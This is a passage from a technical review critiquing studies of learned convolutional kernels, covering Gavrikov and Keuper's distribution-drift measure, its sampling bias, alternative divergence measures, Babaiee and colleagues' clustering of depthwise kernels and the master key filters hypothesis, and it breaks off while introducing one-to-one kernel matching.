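Gavrikov and Keuper take the result for the first layers of classifiers as a reason to doubt the common advice to freeze early layers when adapting a classifier. Despite the apparent conflict, this result and the finding by Yosinski and colleagues that early layers transfer almost perfectly can both be true, because successful transfer doesn't imply that the networks learned the same kernels. Early layers also have far fewer kernels, which inflates *D*.

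Networks from the same family that perform the same task, such as ResNet classifiers, have almost identical distributions unless they contain many near-zero kernels. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude, largely from this similarity, that the choice of starting network matters little. *D* can't support that conclusion on its own, because it ignores which channels a kernel connects. Shuffling all of a ResNet's kernels among its layers and channels would give a *D* of 0 between the original and shuffled networks, but the shuffled network would no longer recognise anything. The survey provides evidence that the overall mix of kernel shapes depends little on the training images, but only a transfer experiment can show how useful a network is as a starting point.

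### Degenerated layers

Gavrikov and Keuper attribute much of the remaining drift to three kinds of what they call degenerated layers. In sparse layers, many kernels are close to zero. In low-diversity layers, the kernels are mostly scaled copies of one another. In random layers, the weights show no relation to their neighbours, which suggests that training changed them little, if at all.

They measure sparsity as the share of sparse kernels in a layer, as defined earlier. For the other two kinds, they compute the principal components of the layer's own kernels and take the entropy of the explained variance:

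$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{9}\hat a_i\,\log_{10}\hat a_i$$

*H* is 0 if all the variance lies along one component and log<sub>10</sub> 9, or 0.95, if the nine components share it equally. Raising 10 to the power *H* gives the number of equally important components that would have the same entropy, which is easier to interpret. *H* averages 0.69 over all layers, which corresponds to about five components. It falls from 0.75 (between five and six components) in early layers to 0.5 (about three) in late ones.

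Small layers have lower entropy by chance, so the threshold for calling a layer random has to depend on its number of kernels, *n*. To find it, Gavrikov and Keuper generated layers of random kernels, with *n* ranging from 2 to about two million, and repeated this 1,000 times for each size. They then fitted a curve to the lowest entropy at each size:

$$T_H(n)=\frac{1.26}{1+e^{-0.89(\log_2 n-2.30)}}-0.31$$

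This gives an entropy threshold of about 0.90 for 64 kernels and 0.95 for very large layers, and a layer above the threshold counts as random. Nothing comparable exists for low diversity or sparsity, and the paper recommends choosing those thresholds case by case.

Oversized networks degenerate most. In their deep layers, sparsity rises and entropy drops almost to 0. A ResNet with 152 layers is oversized for CIFAR-10, where it classified 93.5% of images correctly, while one with nine layers reached 94.8%. Networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images but ten times as many classes, degenerate less.

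Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, studied 3×3 kernels from 71 public models. They found that adversarially trained models had more diverse and less sparse kernels than normal ones, with the largest differences in the first layer and the deepest layers. Thirteen adversarially trained networks hold more than a quarter of the kernels in CNN Filter DB, so a typical public network may have less varied kernels than the database's pooled figures suggest.

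Degeneration is a plausible explanation for particular outliers, but Gavrikov and Keuper haven't shown that it accounts for most of the drift. The survey's introduction attributes most shifts to degeneration, and a poster by Gavrikov and Keuper says that the distributions are mostly independent of task, image category and depth when there is no degeneration. But when they removed degenerated layers and repeated the comparison, they found no clear link between a group's share of such layers and its average drift. They counted a layer as degenerated if it had near-random entropy, or if its entropy was below 0.5 and at least 14% of its kernels were sparse. They attribute the result to the lack of well-founded thresholds, and report that moving the sparsity threshold changes the drift considerably. Classifiers did come closer to other tasks after the removal.

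### How the conclusions changed

*An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), an earlier and smaller version of the survey, covered 391 networks with 524,563,289 kernels in 13,015 layers. It used the same *D*, already weighted by explained variance, and the same 70 bins, so the weighting cannot explain why the two versions reached different conclusions.

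In the earlier version of the survey, Gavrikov and Keuper concluded that shifts between tasks were larger than those within families or between depths, even with related architectures and the same data. The full survey instead describes the shifts as mostly independent of the task. One likely reason is that it covers more networks. The earlier version had only one network for super-resolution (sharpening low-resolution images), a strong outlier, while the later model list has at least four. The evidence for some groups is so limited that a few added networks can change the conclusion about a whole task.

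A follow-up paper, *Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), revised the earlier interpretation of spikes in the medical distributions as a sign that medical networks learn special kernels. It plotted each medical network separately and traced the most prominent spikes to CompNet, a set of three networks that outline the brain in magnetic resonance (MRI) scans. CompNet has so many kernels that it had dominated the medical group's combined distribution.

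Some CompNet layers contain 3×3 kernels whose weights take only two values. Each pair of values allows only 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, patterns, so the coefficients pile up at a limited number of points instead of forming a smooth curve. The researchers suspect that these layers belong to an unusual final stage in which the network combines and reprocesses its own outputs, but the original code was too tangled for them to confirm this. One of the three CompNet networks is listed under CT (computed tomography) in the survey instead of MRI, so this design could have produced spikes in both categories.

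Most of the other medical networks had less striking distributions. One exception was a ResNet-50 for chest X-rays, whose coefficients were concentrated at zero on all nine components. Only about 1% of its kernels were not sparse. The follow-up does not establish whether this network performs as well as the others.

Gavrikov and Keuper then compared networks of the same architecture trained on different images. U-Nets, a common design for segmentation, had similar distributions when trained on medical images and on cars, but a very different one when trained on seismic data. The DenseNet-121 classifier trained on ImageNet differed slightly from most of those trained on medical images. The largest difference came from a medical network trained on pneumonia X-rays. Networks trained on two medical datasets can therefore differ more than a network trained on medical images and one trained on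 ordinary photographs.

The follow-up concludes that medical networks don't learn fundamentally different kernels. This is a reasonable reading, since the most obvious anomaly came from one architecture. But the comparison covered only a handful of networks and used no statistical test, and the seismic U-Net shows that the training images sometimes do matter.

### What the drift cannot detect

*D* compares the components one at a time, so it ignores how a kernel's coefficients go together. The earlier example of two networks with edges along opposite diagonals shows the consequence. If the first two components of a large collection point along V and H, the coefficients are, in suitable units:

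| | On V | On H | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, first kernel | 1 | 1 | Edge along one diagonal |
| Network A, second kernel | −1 | −1 | Same diagonal, opposite sign |
| Network B, first kernel | 1 | −1 | Edge along the other diagonal |
| Network B, second kernel | −1 | 1 | Same diagonal, opposite sign |

All the histograms agree, so *D* is exactly 0, even though the networks have no kernel in common.

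The same problem can arise with any trained network. Shuffling the coefficients of each component separately among the network's kernels could give one kernel the first coefficient of a second kernel and the second coefficient of a third. The histograms don't change, so *D* between the original and shuffled networks is 0, even though the shuffle may have destroyed every original shape. Using principal components doesn't prevent this. Their coefficients are uncorrelated over the whole collection, but they can still be correlated within one network, and uncorrelated coefficients can still depend on each other.

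There is a practical reason to look at one component at a time: a joint histogram with 70 bins in each of nine dimensions would have about 4×10<sup>16</sup> bins, while the entire collection has only 1.5×10<sup>9</sup> kernels. Adding a table of correlations would be simpler and would distinguish network A from network B, because the correlation between the two coefficients is 1 in A and −1 in B.

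Gavrikov and Keuper also made scatter plots of pairs of components and sorted them into four types: "sun" for a round cloud, "spikes" for isolated hotspots, "symbols" for clouds with several peaks or odd shapes, and "point" for coefficients crowded at the centre. Some of these patterns appear only in the joint distribution, which *D* does not measure.

A high *D* therefore shows that two groups of kernels differ, unless the difference is due to sampling. A low *D* is weaker evidence, because it can occur when the kernels have the same shapes, when they have different shapes with the same coefficients, or when the networks are untrained. For example, two untrained networks whose weights were drawn from the same distribution have a *D* close to 0.

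Showing that training creates a shared distribution requires evidence that the distribution of coefficients changes during training and that separately trained networks reach the same distribution. Gavrikov and Keuper provide some evidence of the change by saving a ResNet-9 every ten epochs during training. The coefficients initially had a bell-shaped distribution on each of the nine components. Their spread stayed the same on the major components and shrank on the minor ones.

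### Retraining with new seeds

For the second observation, they trained small-image networks on CIFAR-10 several times, changing only the seed that determines the random starting weights. Ten ResNet-9 networks reached accuracies between 94.6% and 94.9%, and *D* between retrained networks stayed below 5.3×10<sup>−4</sup>. For MobileNetV2, *D* stayed below 2.6×10<sup>−2</sup>, a limit about fifty times higher.

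Both figures are small compared with the typical drift of 0.6 or more between different networks. Gavrikov and Keuper assume that the gap between the two architectures comes from the loss surface, which is the network's error as a function of its weights. They suggest that skip connections smooth this surface in ResNets, while other networks may have more local minima in which different seeds can end up. However, MobileNetV2 also has skip connections.

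A simpler possible explanation is the difference in kernel count. ResNet-9 has 729,280 kernels, and MobileNetV2 has 7,232. Histograms of fewer kernels are noisier, and because *D* can't be negative, this noise raises it even without real drift.

The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose two networks draw their kernels independently from the same distribution, *n* kernels each, and bin *x* has the true probability *p*<sub>x</sub>. The observed shares *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) will both be close to *p*<sub>x</sub>, so the logarithm of their ratio is roughly their difference divided by *p*<sub>x</sub>, and

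$$KL_{\text{sym}}\approx\sum_x\frac{\big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)^2}{p_x}$$

Each share has a sampling variance of *p*<sub>x</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>x</sub>)/*n*, so the squared difference is on average twice that. Put this in, and *p*<sub>x</sub> cancels. With *B* bins, whose probabilities add up to 1, the expected value is

$$E[KL_{\text{sym}}]\approx\frac{2}{n}\sum_x(1-p_x)=\frac{2(B-1)}{n}$$

The weights in *D* sum to 1 and every component has the same expected value, so the expected *D* is also 2(*B* − 1)/*n*. With 70 bins, this is 138/*n*, or 69(1/*n* + 1/*m*) for two networks with different kernel counts *n* and *m*. The table gives this report's own estimates for pairs of equal size, calculated from the kernel counts in the survey's model list.

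| Network | 3×3 kernels | *D* expected from sampling alone | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 Small | 224 | 0.62 | – |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2,720 | 0.051 | – |
| MobileNetV2 for CIFAR-10 | 7,232 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 | 729,280 | 0.00019 | 0.00053 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,257,472 | 0.00011 | – |

Sampling alone would give two MobileNetV2 networks a *D* of about 0.019, nearly three quarters of the reported limit. That limit applies to the largest drift among several runs, which would be somewhat above the average even if sampling were the only cause of drift. Sampling can therefore explain most of the MobileNetV2 figure, and most of its gap from ResNet-9, without any effect of the loss surface. The architectures may still differ for other reasons, but these numbers aren't enough to establish that.

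The estimate is rough. It assumes natural logarithms, which fits the survey's notation, since the entropy formula specifies base 10 and the divergence formula specifies no base. It also assumes that every bin holds several kernels, but a bin at the edge of the range may hold one kernel from one network and none from the other. Such a bin can add more than the estimate allows for, by an amount that depends on ε. The estimate also treats kernels as independent draws, which kernels trained together in one network are not.

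A direct check that avoids most of these assumptions would be to split the kernels of one MobileNetV2 randomly into two halves and compute *D* between them. Any drift between the halves would come from sampling, and because each half has half as many kernels, the formula predicts about 0.038. If the result were close to this, the retrained networks would differ by little more than noise.

Sampling error also affects the survey's other comparisons. For a network with 224 kernels, the estimated sampling error is as large as the typical drift between any two networks in the collection, although the formula is no longer accurate with about three kernels per bin. A network this small will look different from the others regardless of what it has learned. Sampling error also varies between layers. In a ResNet-18, an early 3×3 layer has 4,096 kernels and a late one has 262,144, so the error is 64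 times as large in the early layer. This may explain part of the drift that Gavrikov and Keuper found in the first layers of classifiers, but it cannot explain the drift in the last layers, which have many kernels.

*D* particularly disadvantages depthwise networks, which look less reproducible because they use few kernels. Yet Babaiee and colleagues saw clear repeating patterns by eye in depthwise kernels.

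### Other measures of divergence

Three standard alternatives avoid some of these problems. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each histogram with the average of the two, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

$$JS(P,Q)=\tfrac12 KL(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 KL(Q\,\|\,M)$$

*M* is zero only where both histograms are zero, so empty bins don't need a floor. *JS* can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, which prevents a few spikes from dominating a comparison. Sampling noise is still a problem because, for small differences, *JS* is about an eighth of *KL*<sub>sym</sub>, with signal and noise reduced by the same factor.

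Both measures ignore how far apart two bins are. If all the coefficients in one network are 0.5 and all those in another are 0.6, they can fall into separate bins and count as completely different. The Wasserstein distance takes the gap into account. It is the smallest average distance by which one set of coefficients has to move to become the other. For *n* coefficients in each set, sorted from smallest to largest, it is

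$$W(x,y)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big|x_{(k)}-y_{(k)}\big|$$

This distance requires no bins or ε, and it is in the same units as the coefficients. Noise still pushes it above 0, and using a hundred times as many kernels reduces that effect only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for *D*.

The Wasserstein distance still can't distinguish the two networks with opposite diagonals when it is applied to one component at a time. Measuring it along many random directions, as well as the principal components, would distinguish them. For example, along a direction halfway between V and H, network A's coefficients are far from zero while network B's are exactly zero.

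The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole kernels without any histograms. It requires a function *s*(*x*, *y*) that measures how similar two kernels are, for example

$$s(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2h^2}$$

where the width *h* determines how close two kernels must be to count as similar. The squared discrepancy between groups *A* and *B* is then

$$MMD^2=E\,s(a,a')+E\,s(b,b')-2\,E\,s(a,b)$$

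*E* is the average over all pairs. If the two groups have the same distribution, kernels are on average as similar across the groups as within them, and the squared discrepancy is 0. In the diagonal example with *h* = 1, the average similarity is 0.51 within each network and 0.14 between them, so the squared discrepancy is 0.75.

The table applies all four measures to three invented cases. In the first two, each network has a single coefficient value. The Kullback–Leibler figures use ε = 10⁻⁶.

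| Measure | All at 0.5 against all at 0.6 | All at 0.5 against all at 2.0 | Opposite diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric Kullback–Leibler | 27.6 | 27.6 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Wasserstein, per component | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Squared MMD, *h* = 1 | 0.01 | 1.35 | 0.75 |

The first column matters for networks like CompNet because two layers of two-valued kernels could have almost the same shapes and still get a very large *D* if their spikes fall into neighbouring bins. Spiky distributions may therefore have exaggerated the drift of medical networks in the original survey, in addition to the uneven choice of networks.

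MMD has two further advantages. Leaving out the comparison of each kernel with itself removes the sampling bias, so networks with the same distribution score 0 on average, whatever their size. Researchers can also choose a similarity function that ignores sign or orientation, which lets them use the same definition of sameness for distributions as for pairs of kernels.

One drawback is that the result depends on *h*, since a very small value makes every kernel unlike every other and a very large one makes them all alike. Another is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of kernels. Two MobileNetV2 networks require about 100 million comparisons, which a computer can handle easily, but the largest networks in the survey would require more than 10<sup>15</sup>, so a researcher would have to work with random samples.

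## Surveys that sort individual kernels into clusters

Two networks can have identical coefficients along every principal component and still have no kernel in common, so showing that shapes recur requires comparing whole kernels. Babaiee and colleagues pool the kernels of many networks, cluster them by shape and examine what each cluster contains. For some networks, a handful of shapes accounts for more than 95% of the depthwise kernels, although the standard for matching a kernel to a shape is fairly loose.

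### Bright centres and dark centres

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Echos*, began with two shapes in mind. Many depthwise kernels have a strong spot in the middle and weights of the opposite sign around it, much as some cells in the retina respond to light in one place and are inhibited by light nearby. Neuroscientists model this with a difference of Gaussians, which is a narrow bump minus a wide one:

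$$DoG(x,y)=\frac{A_c}{\gamma^2}\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\gamma^2\sigma^2}-A_s\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}$$

Here σ is the width of the wide bump, and γ < 1 is the ratio of the narrow bump's width to σ. The constants *A*<sub>c</sub> and *A*<sub>s</sub> make the weights sum to zero. A kernel of this shape is called on-centre, and its negative is called off-centre.

One survey scaled each kernel's weights to run from 0 to 1 and applied *k*-means with three clusters, one for each of two shapes and one for everything else. In four designs with large depthwise kernels, two of the cluster averages were a bright spot and a dark spot, and randomly chosen members resembled their cluster's average. The third average had no clear shape.

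However, *k*-means always returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for. If kernels vary most in their centre weight, it will split them into a group with high centres and a group with low ones, even if they form no distinct groups, and the two averages will look like spots. It is therefore important to check whether the individual kernels resemble the average. Babaiee and colleagues ran the same procedure on regular 3×3 kernels from ResNet50, VGG16 and DenseNet201. In ResNet50, one average did look like a spot, but they couldn't see the pattern in the kernels themselves. In the 3×3 depthwise kernels of MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, the spot clusters were still prominent. The comparison is a useful control because the regular and depthwise kernels are the same size and were clustered the same way. But it relies on judgement by eye, and the average cosine between members and their cluster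 average would have measured the resemblance.

### Reducing a kernel to one number

The larger study, which Babaiee and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, covers over a million depthwise kernels of size 5×5 and over a million of size 7×7. They came from public networks trained on ImageNet. The study leaves out each network's first layer, which is a regular convolution. For each kernel size, the procedure was:

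1. Centre every kernel and scale it to length 1.
2. Train an autoencoder whose encoder turns a kernel into a single number between 0 and 1, called its code, and whose decoder turns the code back into a kernel. Training maximises the centred cosine between the original kernel and the rebuilt one.
3. Decode 500 evenly spaced codes and lay the resulting kernels out in a row. The shapes change gradually along the row, and the researchers label by hand the stretches where a clear pattern appears.
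4. Decode 10,000 codes sampled uniformly from the same range, compare each trained kernel with all 10,000 decoded kernels, and keep the nearest. This step doesn't use the encoder, which may not have picked the best code.
5. Assign the kernel to that code's cluster if the dissimilarity, one minus the centred cosine, is below 0.3 for 7×7 kernels or 0.2 for 5×5 kernels. Otherwise leave it unassigned.

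The survey encodes each kernel as a single number because this makes the clusters easy to see and label, although a code of several numbers would have reproduced the kernels more accurately. The threshold is stricter for 5×5 kernels than for larger ones because unrelated kernels resemble each other more when they have fewer dimensions.

The 7×7 kernels have ten labelled patterns. Two are on-centre and off-centre spots, and two are crosses with a bright or a dark centre. Four are first derivatives of the difference of Gaussians, which detect horizontal or vertical edges, with a positive and a negative version for each direction. The last two are second derivatives, which look like a stripe between two stripes of the opposite sign.

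In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, spots are the most common pattern, followed by crosses and then edges, while second derivatives are rare. Crosses become more common with depth and make up almost all the recognised kernels in the last layer. EfficientNet-B4 has few crosses, but one of its layers has its own pattern, a solid square shifted towards a corner of the grid.

Some of the evidence that these patterns are real doesn't depend on the autoencoder. When Babaiee and colleagues plotted ConvNeXt's 7×7 kernels along their first three principal components, the points formed separate clumps, which a projection would not create from a smooth cloud. They also tracked a ConvMixer during training, and the patterns emerged gradually over 50 epochs, starting with the on-centre spot. They then trained EfficientNet-B4 from two different seeds for 50 epochs, and in both runs the patterns varied from layer to layer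 in a similar way to the public model. This is the study's only controlled retraining, and it supports the claim that the patterns recur when the architecture and training images are fixed.

### How many kernels the clusters cover

The shares below are for 7×7 kernels in networks trained on 1,000-class ImageNet. The HorNet and MogaNet networks also use depthwise kernels.

| Family | Smaller version | Kernels assigned | Larger version | Kernels assigned |
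|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | Tiny | 97.3% | Huge | 82.1% |
| ConvNeXt | Tiny | 95.2% | Large | 91.3% |
| HorNet | Tiny | 80.7% | Large | 68.6% |
| MogaNet | Small | 78.9% | XLarge | 55.3% |
| ConvMixer | 512 channels | 58.0% | 768 channels | 56.7% |

For 5×5 kernels, the shares range from 50% in a pruned EfficientNet to 87% in MobileNetV3 Large. These shares aren't comparable with those in the table because of the stricter threshold.

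Babaiee and colleagues conclude that more accurate models generally have more clusterable kernels, and they suggest a link with generalisation. Their own figures give little support to the conclusion about accuracy. In every family in the table, coverage falls as models get larger, although larger models are usually more accurate. Across the ten networks in the paper's main table, the correlation between accuracy and coverage is 0.50, but it falls to 0.07 without ConvMixer (an original calculation).

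They also report higher coverage with more training data, but the results depend on the model family. Training on ImageNet-22k, a much larger collection with about 22,000 classes, raises coverage in ConvNeXt V2 Large from 90.8% to 96.6%. In the original ConvNeXt, it lowers coverage from 95.2% to 88.1% for Tiny and from 91.3% to 88.9% for Large, and barely changes it for the two sizes in between.

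Part of ConvNeXt's lead may come from the autoencoder's training data. Based on the number of blocks and channels in each version, the two ConvNeXt families hold roughly 775,000 of the 7×7 kernels on the study's model list. That is probably most of the pool, and an autoencoder that encodes each kernel as a single number will fit the most common kind best. Many of these networks are also not independent, because the list includes both ConvNeXt models trained on ImageNet-22k and copies of the same models fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Training the autoencoder without any ConvNeXt kernels and then measuring coverage on ConvNeXt would show how well the shapes generalize.

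Babaiee and colleagues attribute ConvMixer's low share to noise in its kernels, many of which seem to have a familiar shape underneath but miss the threshold. To test this, they started a ConvMixer from kernels that already had the labelled shapes and trained it for 50 epochs. Afterwards, 96% of its kernels met the threshold, and it classified 69.0% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 66.4% when started from ordinary random weights. The shapes therefore seem useful to this network, though the researchers ran the experiment only once. The 96% is weak evidence that training leads to these shapes, because the kernels started with them and the proportions of the patterns hardly changed.

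### What the threshold lets through

A dissimilarity of 0.3 corresponds to a centred cosine of 0.7. The table shows what different thresholds would accept. The third column gives the largest amount of unrelated noise that can be added to a copy of a shape with the copy still passing, relative to the squared length of the shape. The last column gives the largest angle by which two otherwise identical edge detectors can differ and still count as the same.

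| Threshold | Pattern left unexplained | Noise allowed | Difference in edge direction allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 51% | 104% | 46° |
| 0.20 | 36% | 56% | 37° |
| 0.10 | 19% | 23% | 26° |
| 0.05 | 10% | 11% | 18° |

A kernel that is half noise can thus pass the 7×7 threshold. A diagonal edge detector also passes as a horizontal or vertical one, since its cosine with each is 0.71, so the coverage figures can't establish that edge detectors tend to be horizontal or vertical. Width also has little effect. On a large grid and before centring, two round Gaussian spots have a cosine of 0.8 even when one is twice as wide as the other. Babaiee and colleagues acknowledged this looseness in their 2025 paper, describing the earlier categories as allowing a continuum of widths and noise.

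The study reports coverage at only one threshold for each kernel size, so how coverage varies with the threshold is unknown. The ConvMixer results show that the choice can matter a great deal. If most ConvNeXt kernels have a dissimilarity below 0.05, the shapes recur closely, but if a typical value is 0.25, they recur only roughly. A histogram of the dissimilarities, which the procedure already computes, would distinguish these cases.

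### Would random kernels pass?

Babaiee and colleagues do not report running random or regular kernels through the autoencoder. Geometry gives a rough idea of what the result would be for random kernels.

Centred kernels of length 1 lie on a sphere in *d* dimensions, and as the code runs from 0 to 1, the decoded kernels trace a curve on that sphere. Neighbouring codes give almost the same kernel, so sampling 10,000 of them is nothing like having 10,000 independent chances. What counts is the length of the curve, *L*. A full circle around the sphere has length 2π, and the probability that a random kernel has a cosine above *c* with some point on it is (1 − *c*²) raised to the power (*d* − 2)/2. For a curve of another length, the probability is at most about

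$$P\approx\frac{L}{2\pi}\,(1-c^2)^{(d-2)/2}$$

plus a small contribution from its two ends. Suppose the curve visits ten shapes, each at a right angle to the one before. Then *L* is 9 × π/2, or 2.25 full circles.

| Random kernels | Dimension | Cosine required | Share that would pass, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7, independent weights | 48 | 0.7 | 4 in 10 million |
| 5×5, independent weights | 24 | 0.8 | 3 in 100,000 |
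| 7×7, smooth | 9.4 | 0.7 | about 20% |
| 3×3, independent weights | 8 | 0.7 | about 32% |

Kernels with independent weights would almost never pass at the two larger sizes, so searching through many codes doesn't explain ConvNeXt's 95%. For smooth 7×7 kernels, the estimate uses the effective dimension from the earlier invented example, and the chance of passing is no longer negligible.

A more serious problem is that trained kernels tend to vary most at the centre of the grid. Suppose the weights of a random 7×7 kernel are independent, but the centre weight has as much variance as the other 48 combined. About a third of such kernels have a centred cosine above 0.7 with a bright or dark spot one pixel wide. If the centre weight has 80% of the total variance, about six in ten do (both are original estimates). The matching kernels would count as on-centre or off-centre, even though they contain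 no learned shape beyond a variable centre. Since spots are the most common clusters, this effect alone could account for some of the coverage, but it could hardly explain the edges or the crosses.

A fair control would be to train a second autoencoder on the covariance-matched random kernels described earlier, because the curve adapts to whatever data it is trained on. Without this control, the 7×7 results are good evidence that kernels aren't random noise, but weaker evidence that they fall into ten distinct types.

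The 3×3 row of the table shows that coverage would mean much less at that size. Babaiee and colleagues found that the autoencoder didn't fit 3×3 kernels well, which they attribute to the smaller angles between kernels. This is a little puzzling, because a curve should pass near more kernels in a low-dimensional space. They instead sorted the 3×3 kernels into ten clusters with *k*-means and again saw spots and edges in MobileNetV3.

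### What a one-number code can miss

A single number describes position along a curve, but kernels vary in several ways at once. An edge detector has both a direction and a width, so covering every combination would take a surface. The curve covers only part of that surface, and the loose threshold allows kernels elsewhere on the surface to count as matches.

The curve is also continuous, so between two clear patterns it must pass through shapes that match neither. A trained kernel close to one of these shapes also has a low dissimilarity. Coverage therefore measures how many kernels lie near the curve, which may be more than the number near one of the ten patterns.

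A shape could also recur in every ConvMixer and go unassigned because the curve doesn't pass near it, so an unassigned kernel isn't necessarily unique to its network. Babaiee and colleagues could not explain why one layer of HorNet Tiny has almost no assigned kernels and samples that look patternless.

Even the labelled patterns aren't cleanly separated. Babaiee and colleagues suggest modelling a cross as the sum of a vertical ridge and a horizontal one:

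$$e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}+e^{-y^2/2\sigma^2}$$

With σ = 0.5 on a 7×7 grid, this cross has a centred cosine of 0.60 with a round spot of the same width. But Babaiee and colleagues point out that real crosses have stronger centres than the formula gives, and adding one more copy of the spot raises the cosine to 0.75, which is within the threshold (another original calculation). Whether the 18 versions of ConvNeXt V2 agree depends on whether a cross counts as a kind of spot. They split into a set of 11 and a set of 7 with different proportions of patterns. When Babaiee and colleagues merged the crosses with the spots of the same sign, the difference disappeared, and bright and dark centres each made up nearly half of the merged group.

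### Why regular kernels can look unstructured and still have low drift

Gavrikov and Keuper found low drift in a collection made up almost entirely of regular kernels. This result and the lack of visible structure in regular kernels concern different questions, although they seem to conflict.

A drift *D* close to 0 means that two networks' kernels have similar overall distributions, but those distributions need not contain clusters. If the kernels of two large networks all come from the same broad, bell-shaped distribution, *D* is close to 0 even though no particular shape recurs. Depthwise kernels, at least in ConvNeXt, do seem to form clusters.

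The distribution of regular kernels has some structure, since its entropy is well below that of independent weights, but this structure is hard to see in a sample of pictures. Near-zero kernels may make the sample look more disordered, because scaling each kernel separately before drawing it would amplify their noise.

Regular kernels could still form clusters. Babaiee and colleagues judged them by eye and with three clusters per network, so they could easily have missed a rare pattern.

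### The master key filters hypothesis

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues generalized these observations. They propose that there are sets of filters "general for visual data", and that depthwise kernels tend to converge to them whatever the dataset, task or architecture. The hypothesis does not specify the number of filters or a measure of similarity. It also does not mention depth, although the paper argues that kernels are equally general in all layers. In their later paper, Babaiee and colleagues narrowed the claim to a single set of eight filters.

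Without a similarity measure, the original hypothesis is hard to refute. Under a loose enough threshold, almost any collection of smooth kernels would count as converging to a few shapes, while under a strict one, even two runs of the same network may not. The paper's main evidence comes from moving frozen kernels between networks. Like Yosinski and colleagues' experiment, this tests whether kernels are useful in another network, not whether the same kernels recur there.

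The clustering studies support the hypothesis for different architectures trained on ImageNet, but less so for different datasets. When Babaiee and colleagues trained a ConvMixer on only ten ImageNet classes, deliberately letting it overfit, its kernels showed no clear patterns. Kernels trained on CIFAR-10 showed none either, both in the same network and in the models from the earlier on-centre study. In that study, starting ConvMixer with spot-shaped kernels raised its ImageNet accuracy from 64.0% to 66.3%, but brought little or no improvement on CIFAR-10. Babaiee and colleagues infer that the patterns depend on varied training images. The networks may also have been too large for the task, since Gavrikov and Keuper found that oversized networks develop defective layers. Under either explanation, "regardless of dataset" should be limited to datasets that are large and varied enough for the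 network.

### Ten types, eight or four

The number of types of depthwise kernel depends on which differences count. The ten labelled patterns include separate bright and dark versions. Ignoring sign reduces them to five: a spot, a cross, a horizontal edge, a vertical edge and a second derivative. Ignoring 90-degree rotations as well merges the two edges, leaving four.

The eight master key filters come from a fit that already ignores sign. Lindeberg and colleagues sorted them by type into four classes, the largest being the off-centre edge detectors, Filters 1 to 4. They did not test whether rotating one filter gives another, but their measurements are consistent with these four being quarter-turn copies. The weights of each are centred between 0.56 and 0.69 pixels from the middle of the grid, with each filter offset in a different one of four directions. In all four, the weights change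 from negative to positive in the same way relative to the direction of the offset. The copies are only approximate, since the edge direction of Filter 2 is tilted by about 16 degrees.

| Starting point | Differences ignored | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labelled patterns | Strength and offset | 10 |
| Ten labelled patterns | Strength, offset and sign | 5 |
| Ten labelled patterns | Strength, offset, sign and quarter turns | 4 |
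| Eight master key filters | Strength, offset and sign | 8 |
| Eight master key filters | Strength, offset, sign and quarter turns | 4 |
| Eight master key filters | As above, plus any dissimilarity below 0.3 | 3 or fewer |

The last row follows because Filters 7 and 8 have a centred cosine of about 0.91, well within the threshold that the clustering study used for 7×7 kernels.

Both starting points lead to four types, but the types differ. The first group includes a cross and a second derivative, while the second has two kinds of edge detector and two kinds of spot. The eight aren't a refinement of the ten, because they come from a different procedure, and they aren't the "eight main classes" mentioned in the introduction to the 2024 paper either. The ten are stretches of a row of decoded kernels that looked distinct to the researchers. The eight are individual kernels, decoded from a similar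 autoencoder and chosen by a search for the smallest set that preserved one network's accuracy. Such a search can drop a pattern even if it is easy to recognise.

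## Matching kernels one to one between two trained networks

Two networks can both contain edge detectors but differ in how many they have and how those detectors are oriented. Clustering can miss these differences because it only groups kernels by type. A stricter test pairs each kernel in one network with a different kernel in the other and measures how similar the paired kernels are. The similarity is usually low for networks trained from different random initializations. However, most of the evidence comes from comparing whole filters, and two filters can fail to match even when they contain the same kernels.

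### Three ways to choose partners

Suppose network A has kernels *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>3</sub>, network B has kernels *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>3</sub>, and their cosine similarities are:

| | *b*<sub>1</sub> | *b*<sub>2</sub> | *b*<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*<sub>1</sub> | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| *a*<sub>2</sub> | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| *a*<sub>3</sub> | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Greedy matching pairs the two kernels with the highest similarity, crosses out their row and column, and repeats. It pairs *a*<sub>1</sub> with *b*<sub>1</sub> at 0.90, then *a*<sub>3</sub> with *b*<sub>3</sub> at 0.30. This leaves *a*<sub>2</sub> with *b*<sub>2</sub> at 0.20, so the mean similarity is 0.47.

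Optimal matching looks for the one-to-one pairing *p* with the highest total, which mathematicians call the assignment problem:

$$\max_{p}\ \sum_{i} s\big(a_i,\,b_{p(i)}\big)$$

Here the best pairing matches *a*<sub>1</sub> with *b*<sub>2</sub>, its second-best match, at 0.80. This leaves *b*<sub>1</sub> available for *a*<sub>2</sub> at 0.85, and the mean rises to 0.65.

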